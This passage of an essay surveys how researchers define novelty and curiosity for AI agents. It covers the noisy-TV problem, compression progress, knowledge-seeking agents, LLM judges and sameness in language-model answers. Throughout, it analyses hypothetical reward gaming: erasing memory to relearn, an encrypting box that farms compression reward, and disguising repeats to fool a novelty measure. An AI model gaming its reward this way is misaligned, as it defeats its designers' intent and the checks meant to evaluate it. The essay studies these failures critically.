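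In a richer environment, the rule fails in the opposite way because nothing counts as a repeat. An agent that treats each picture on a screen as a separate state can collect the full bonus from random static indefinitely. Yudkowsky's video-game player could do much the same with recoloured levels. Programmers avoid this by grouping similar states before counting visits, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber say the measure then depends completely on the grouping.

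### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another rule pays for surprise. The agent has a model that predicts what it will see next, and its reward is

−log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model gave to what the agent then saw. Something the model was certain of earns nothing, and the result of a fair coin flip earns 1 bit.

Measuring novelty by prediction error works badly wherever the world contains randomness. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict every movement, so its error stays high and it stays curious about the leaves, even though they don't matter to it. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after a version in which the agent finds a television showing static.

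Suppose an agent can spend ten frames either watching a screen that shows a new coin flip in every frame or in a maze it can learn. In the maze, the agent's prediction error is 1 bit in the first frame and halves in each frame after that.

| Rule | Coin-flip screen | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 10 | 1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512 = 1.998 |
| Reward for the fall in error | 0 | 1 − 1/512 = 0.998 |

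An agent that maximises prediction error watches the screen rather than exploring the maze. The screen's advantage grows with the agent's time horizon, because the maze can produce at most 2 bits of error in total, while the screen produces 1 bit per frame indefinitely. If the agent is rewarded for reducing its prediction error, it chooses the maze instead.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment on the problem, now mainly of historical interest. It trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them old Atari video games, with prediction error as their only reward. Without any reward for points, one version still outscored random button-pressing in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them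 back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

Burda and colleagues suggest that surprise worked so well because game designers lead players through a series of new challenges. Surprise is therefore a decent proxy for success in a well-made game, and Goodhart's law causes little trouble until something like the television appears.

To produce this problem deliberately, the researchers used a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last. Agents trained only on this reward never found it, while agents that were also rewarded for curiosity, measured as prediction error, usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and let the agent change the channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. The reward in the last room still gave these agents a reason to leave the television, which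 an agent rewarded only for prediction error would not have had.

Researchers have tried many remedies. One is to predict only those features of the world that the agent's actions affect, so that it ignores the leaves. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails if the agent holds the remote control, because the static is then a result of its actions. A second remedy has the agent predict how a fixed, randomly built network will respond to each state, instead of predicting what comes next. A third estimates how much of the prediction error is noise and subtracts it. A fourth trains several models and rewards the agent when they disagree, since models trained on plenty of static should all make the same prediction about it.

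### Rewarding progress

The bottom row of the table follows the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal that an agent should earn a reward for getting better at predicting something, however much error remains. The agent earns no reward from static, which it can't learn to predict, or from a maze it already knows.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, states the idea in terms of data compression. Let C(h) be the number of bits that the agent needs to store its whole history h, including the bits that describe its model of the world. When learning changes the model, the reward is

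C_old(h) − C_new(h),

the number of bits saved. Someone who notices that a long list of numbers is just the squares of 1, 2, 3 and so on can replace the list with a short rule, and the saving is her reward. An agent that maximises this reward looks for patterns it has not found yet but soon could. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) says that it will get bored by things it can already compress. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of human art, science, music and humour.

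This is close to Yudkowsky's learning test, and it seems to give the right result for Peer, whose later table legs would save him almost no bits. It also does well in experiments. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent with the difference between its previous model's expected error and its current model's actual error. In their simplest test, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture, and a picture of a 1 led to a randomly chosen picture of another digit. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A method that subtracts the expected noise took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the random pictures more.

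A third method in the same test never stopped preferring the random pictures. It rewards an agent according to how far what the agent sees now is from the nearest thing it remembers from the same episode, which is almost exactly what "novelty" has meant so far. A new random picture is often different from the earlier ones. The definition can be correct but incomplete, and still lead an agent to the television, because people want more from novelty than difference.

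Hou and colleagues also tested several rewards on a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 groups and counted how many the car reached. In a noisy version of the test, the agent had an extra control that replaced its view with random numbers.

| What the agent earns a reward for | Groups reached without noise | Groups reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
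| Error in predicting features that it can affect | 91% | 13% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33% | 13% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91% | 61% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82% | 54% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but three of the other rewards did better than learning progress when there was no noise. The lead of learning progress over disagreement in the last column is also well within the variation between runs, and each method had only five runs.

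*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares Schmidhuber's early designs in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show random pixels. When an agent was rewarded for prediction error, its model's average error on the learnable half was 7.11 after 35,000 steps, no better than the unavoidable error of about 7.07 on the noisy half. When an agent was rewarded for improving its predictions, the error on the learnable half was 2.94.

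Progress has to count losses as well as gains. If an agent received a reward of 0.998 bits for learning a maze and no penalty for forgetting it, it could wipe its memory and learn the same maze again for more reward, like the planner that erased a listener's memory of concerts. If the penalty for forgetting equals the reward for learning, forgetting and relearning the maze adds nothing to the total.

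### An endless supply of easy lessons

Rewarding learning progress solves the problem of noise, but an agent can still game the reward with trivial lessons. Suppose a machine produces a new small maze every ten frames, each as easy as the first. The agent earns nearly 10 bits over 100 frames. It would earn only 5 from a hard problem that shows no progress for 99 frames and then removes 5 bits of error at once. An agent that maximises progress will therefore keep doing mazes for as long as the machine runs. To most people, this would seem as repetitive as the table legs.

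In 2009, after Schmidhuber gave a talk proposing compression progress as the best goal for an artificial mind, Yudkowsky found a far more efficient way to game that goal. The agent could build a box that encrypts a long stream of 0s or 1s and then reveals the key. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out this objection.

Suppose the stream is a million 0s and the key has 128 bits. Without the key, the encrypted stream looks random, so storing it takes about a million bits. With the key, the agent can replace it with an instruction to write a million 0s and encrypt them with that key, which might take 1,000 bits. The reward is the saving, about 999,000 bits. The box then picks another key and starts again. The agent knows exactly how the box works but can't guess the next key, so the next stream will also take about a million bits to store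 at first. Arbital argues that the formula would score the box much higher than art and science, even though the box is much worse by Schmidhuber's own standard of what is good.

A designer could reward the agent only for progress on data it did not produce itself, but the agent would then have a reason to get somebody else to run the box. The designer could instead reward only lessons that help with many later problems, which is what Yudkowsky means by a deep insight. The agent could then encrypt a million different streams with one key, so that learning the key solved a million problems. Both repairs bring the formula closer to what people want, but the agent could still satisfy either one without serving its purpose.

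Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, also warns that some things that are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition don't interest people. He adds that people want rewards arranged so that they don't tire of them too soon, and that this wish often overrides any desire for compression progress. If so, the definition leaves out part of the human taste for novelty even when nobody is gaming it.

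Schmidhuber has since revised the idea. In their 2026 paper, he and Vincent Herrmann object that measures of progress come too late, because an agent has to learn something before it can find out how much there was to learn. They propose calling a subject interesting if there is probably more to learn from it. They prove in an abstract model that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same trend in experiments with three very simple kinds of computer program. An agent that followed this rule would give up on subjects that had produced no breakthroughs for a long time, but it would keep studying the encrypting box, which produces a breakthrough every time it reveals a key.

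### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *knowledge-seeking agents* have no external reward at all and want only to find out what kind of world they are in. They are mathematical ideals, too demanding for any real computer to run exactly. Such an agent starts with a weight w(ν) for every hypothesis ν about its environment, and combines the hypotheses into an overall probability ξ for whatever it might observe next. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, describes three versions:

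| Agent | Reward for an observation e |
|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(e) |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ w_new(ν) log₂ [w_new(ν) / w_old(ν)] |

The first two agents seek observations they considered improbable. In a deterministic world, this makes them excellent investigators, because an observation can seem improbable only if they don't yet know how that world works. In a world with chance, a rich enough source of noise traps them. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) says that the Shannon version "gets distracted by noise in the environment" instead of distinguishing between environments.

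The Kullback–Leibler agent is rewarded for changes in the weights it gives to its hypotheses. Suppose both agents know that a screen shows fair coin flips, and consider it equally likely that a closed box contains a red or a blue ball. Each frame of the screen earns the Shannon agent 1 bit, but earns the Kullback–Leibler agent nothing because its weights don't change. Opening the box earns either agent 1 bit, once. Orseau proved that the Kullback–Leibler agent does as well as possible by its own measure in the long run, even in worlds that contain chance.

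The agent's preferences still differ from people's. If the screen were replaced with a book of a billion random digits, the agent would earn about 3.3 bits for each digit it read, because the digits are fixed facts about the world and each one rules out nine-tenths of the remaining possibilities. It would rather read the book than learn one surprising law of physics that it could state in fewer bits. In a world simple enough to understand completely, the agent can become certain of everything. Every action then earns zero, so it has no reason to prefer a varied future to a repetitive one.

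### Letting a language model judge

Since formulas keep paying for trivia, some researchers have turned to a judge that has read what people find worthwhile. *OMNI* (2023) starts from the difficulty that an agent facing an endless range of tasks should practise those that are both learnable and interesting, and that nobody can define "interesting". It therefore asks a large language model, on the grounds that such models have absorbed human notions of interestingness from human writing. In simplified form, the rule is

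priority of a task = learning progress × the model's judgement of its interest.

A judge like this could give the encrypting box a zero, which none of the formulas above would do.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that a language model generates as computer code. For each new task, the program retrieves a fixed number of the most similar tasks from an archive of earlier ones. A language model then judges whether the new task is interesting, for example because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile.

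An agent that maximised the judge's approval would pursue any task the judge approves, including tasks with impressive descriptions but little substance. It could also exploit the archive search. If the search misses a near-duplicate, perhaps because the same task is described in unusual words, the judge compares the task only with unrelated ones and reasonably classifies it as new.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will keep working as machines improve. A machine may learn nothing from what a person would find instructive to learn next, and a language model has no special insight into what it is about to learn. This objection is serious if the goal is for machines to improve themselves without limit. But human taste is the right standard for a future that people would find interesting, and OMNI's only weakness there is that the model's judgement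 is an imperfect copy of that taste.

### Sameness in the answers of language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT already give repetitive answers without being asked to. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed only two main groups, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver.

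To measure sameness, the researchers used a program to turn each answer into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. They then compared the lists by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers to different questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. The 50 most similar answers to a question typically came from about eight models.

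Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using some of the original answers and new ones from 15 mostly more recent models. They found one dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and 90.2 per cent of the original ones, while the weaver appeared in 3.3 per cent of the originals. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

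Their more important criticism is that two answers to the same question share a subject, a length and a style, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of all pairs did. The answers therefore do converge, though less than the original comparison suggested. Newer models have not obviously improved, since the average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8.

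Nobody knows whether people would do better, because neither team has a matching set of human answers. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid volunteers online, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The usual way of training these models helps explain the sameness. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program scores each answer separately, so the average score is highest when the model gives the highest-scoring answer every time. The proof that led to endless concerts has the same form, with periods in place of probabilities.

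In practice, training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps some of the variety. But the people who compare answers also push the model toward conventional ones, which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes to *typicality bias*, the tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), this preference appears even between equally correct answers, so a program that predicted people's preferences perfectly would still favour conventional ones.

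A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that all answers are equally good, but each one's score rises with the logarithm of its original probability. Training under the standard penalty then raises every original probability to some power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model calls time a river in 50 per cent of its answers, a thief in 30 per cent and a weaver in 20 per cent, and the power is 3, the trained model's percentages are 78, 17 and 5, even though the river was only slightly more familiar and no better.

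As in the replay scenario, the score doesn't depend on the other items in the collection, so it can't reward variety among them. The two cases are otherwise very different, because nobody lives through a language model's answers one after another, and a thousand people who each ask for one metaphor may all be happy with the same one about a river. Any harm comes when one person asks many times, or when a whole culture takes its phrases from the same few sources. Sameness is sometimes even a virtue, since a question with one true answer should produce only one kind of answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which studies the names that models keep reusing in stories, cites a finding that 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test of truthfulness produced only one kind of answer after training on preferences.

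*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that the fixed conversation templates that models use reduce variety, so training on preferences is not the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models are more varied than the human writing they should match, and that further training on examples can correct either too much variety or too little.

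*Verbalized Sampling* also offers a remedy that needs no further training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. Because all five jokes are part of one answer, the model takes the others into account as it writes each one. Similarly, adding past concerts to the state let the planner take those concerts into account.

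Drawing more answers from a model adds less variety than one might expect. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why the usual ways of making a model's word choice more random often fail to recover meaningful variety, and warns that counting different answers is misleading when many of them are bad.

### Diminishing returns over a long run

Someone could explain a preference for variety to a language model instead of training it in. Suppose she tells the model that x units of one good and y units of another are together worth √x + √y, and asks it to divide 100 units between them. An even split is worth about 14.1 and putting everything into one good is worth 10, so a model that can do the arithmetic should choose the even split.

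BioBlue, a set of tests that Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether models keep following instructions over many rounds. Some of the tests require balancing goods with diminishing returns, and others require keeping a quantity near a target. The models often did well at first, then began to accumulate one thing without limit and usually didn't go back. Since they did well at first, they had apparently understood the task.

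The cause is uncertain. A model's own earlier moves are part of the text it is continuing, so after a run of similar moves it may be copying the pattern rather than trying to get more of anything. The tests were also very simple, and the models are old. Still, the results show that a short test can miss this kind of failure, since an agent that behaves sensibly for ten rounds may have a weakness that only appears in the fiftieth. This is a problem for testing a preference for variety, which matters most over long stretches.

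### Measuring sameness

Each of these definitions needs a way to decide when two things are the same. Visit counts depend on how states are grouped. Prediction error and learning progress depend on the model, for which two mazes are alike if learning one makes the other predictable. OMNI-EPIC searches its archive, and studies of language models use embeddings. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines diversity as the average rarity of what a model writes, given the context, but how rare a sentence is depends on which other sentences count as versions of it.

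Schaeffer and colleagues found that such a measure can rise while the variety of ideas barely changes. They asked the 15 models for metaphors in five new ways, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. With that prompt, one measure of how widely the embeddings spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8, while the estimated number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Under the strongest prompts, the share of answers that expressed no classifiable idea rose from 20 per cent to around 40 per cent. The most common idea did become less common among the classifiable answers, so the prompts had some effect, but a much smaller one than the embeddings suggest.

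Nobody in that experiment was trying to fool the measure, but an agent rewarded for spread would have reason to prefer the unclassifiable answers. It might also learn to answer with a list. In the answers about time, the number of different metaphors, adjusted for how common each was, fell from 6.2 to 1.9 without the answers that listed several metaphors.

Better measures would help, and Schaeffer and colleagues call for one that matches human judgements of similarity. They say no existing measure has passed such a test at the scale at which people now use it. Using a language model as the judge also has faults, because models tend to favour text that resembles their own and their ratings change with the wording of the request.

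Even a measure of novelty that almost always matched human judgement might fail if an agent searched hard for its errors. If it classed a disguised repeat as new once in a thousand times, the error would hardly matter to someone choosing tonight's concert. But an agent that can try 10,000 independent disguises for its favourite moment has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. It can then reuse that disguise whenever the measure has lost the record of it or fails to detect the repeat. If each disguise works only once, the agent can keep looking for others.

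The harder an agent searches for ways to game a measure of novelty, the better the measure has to be. A rough measure may be enough to make a chatbot's stories less alike, because little effort goes into gaming it. If an agent controls a whole future and wants to repeat one moment, the measure would need to have no mistakes that the agent could find. Correcting each mistake after it appears would not be enough, because the agent would learn from the correction where to look next. It would be safer if the agent itself cared whether the moment was really new, but someone would then have to define "really new" in a form the agent could learn.
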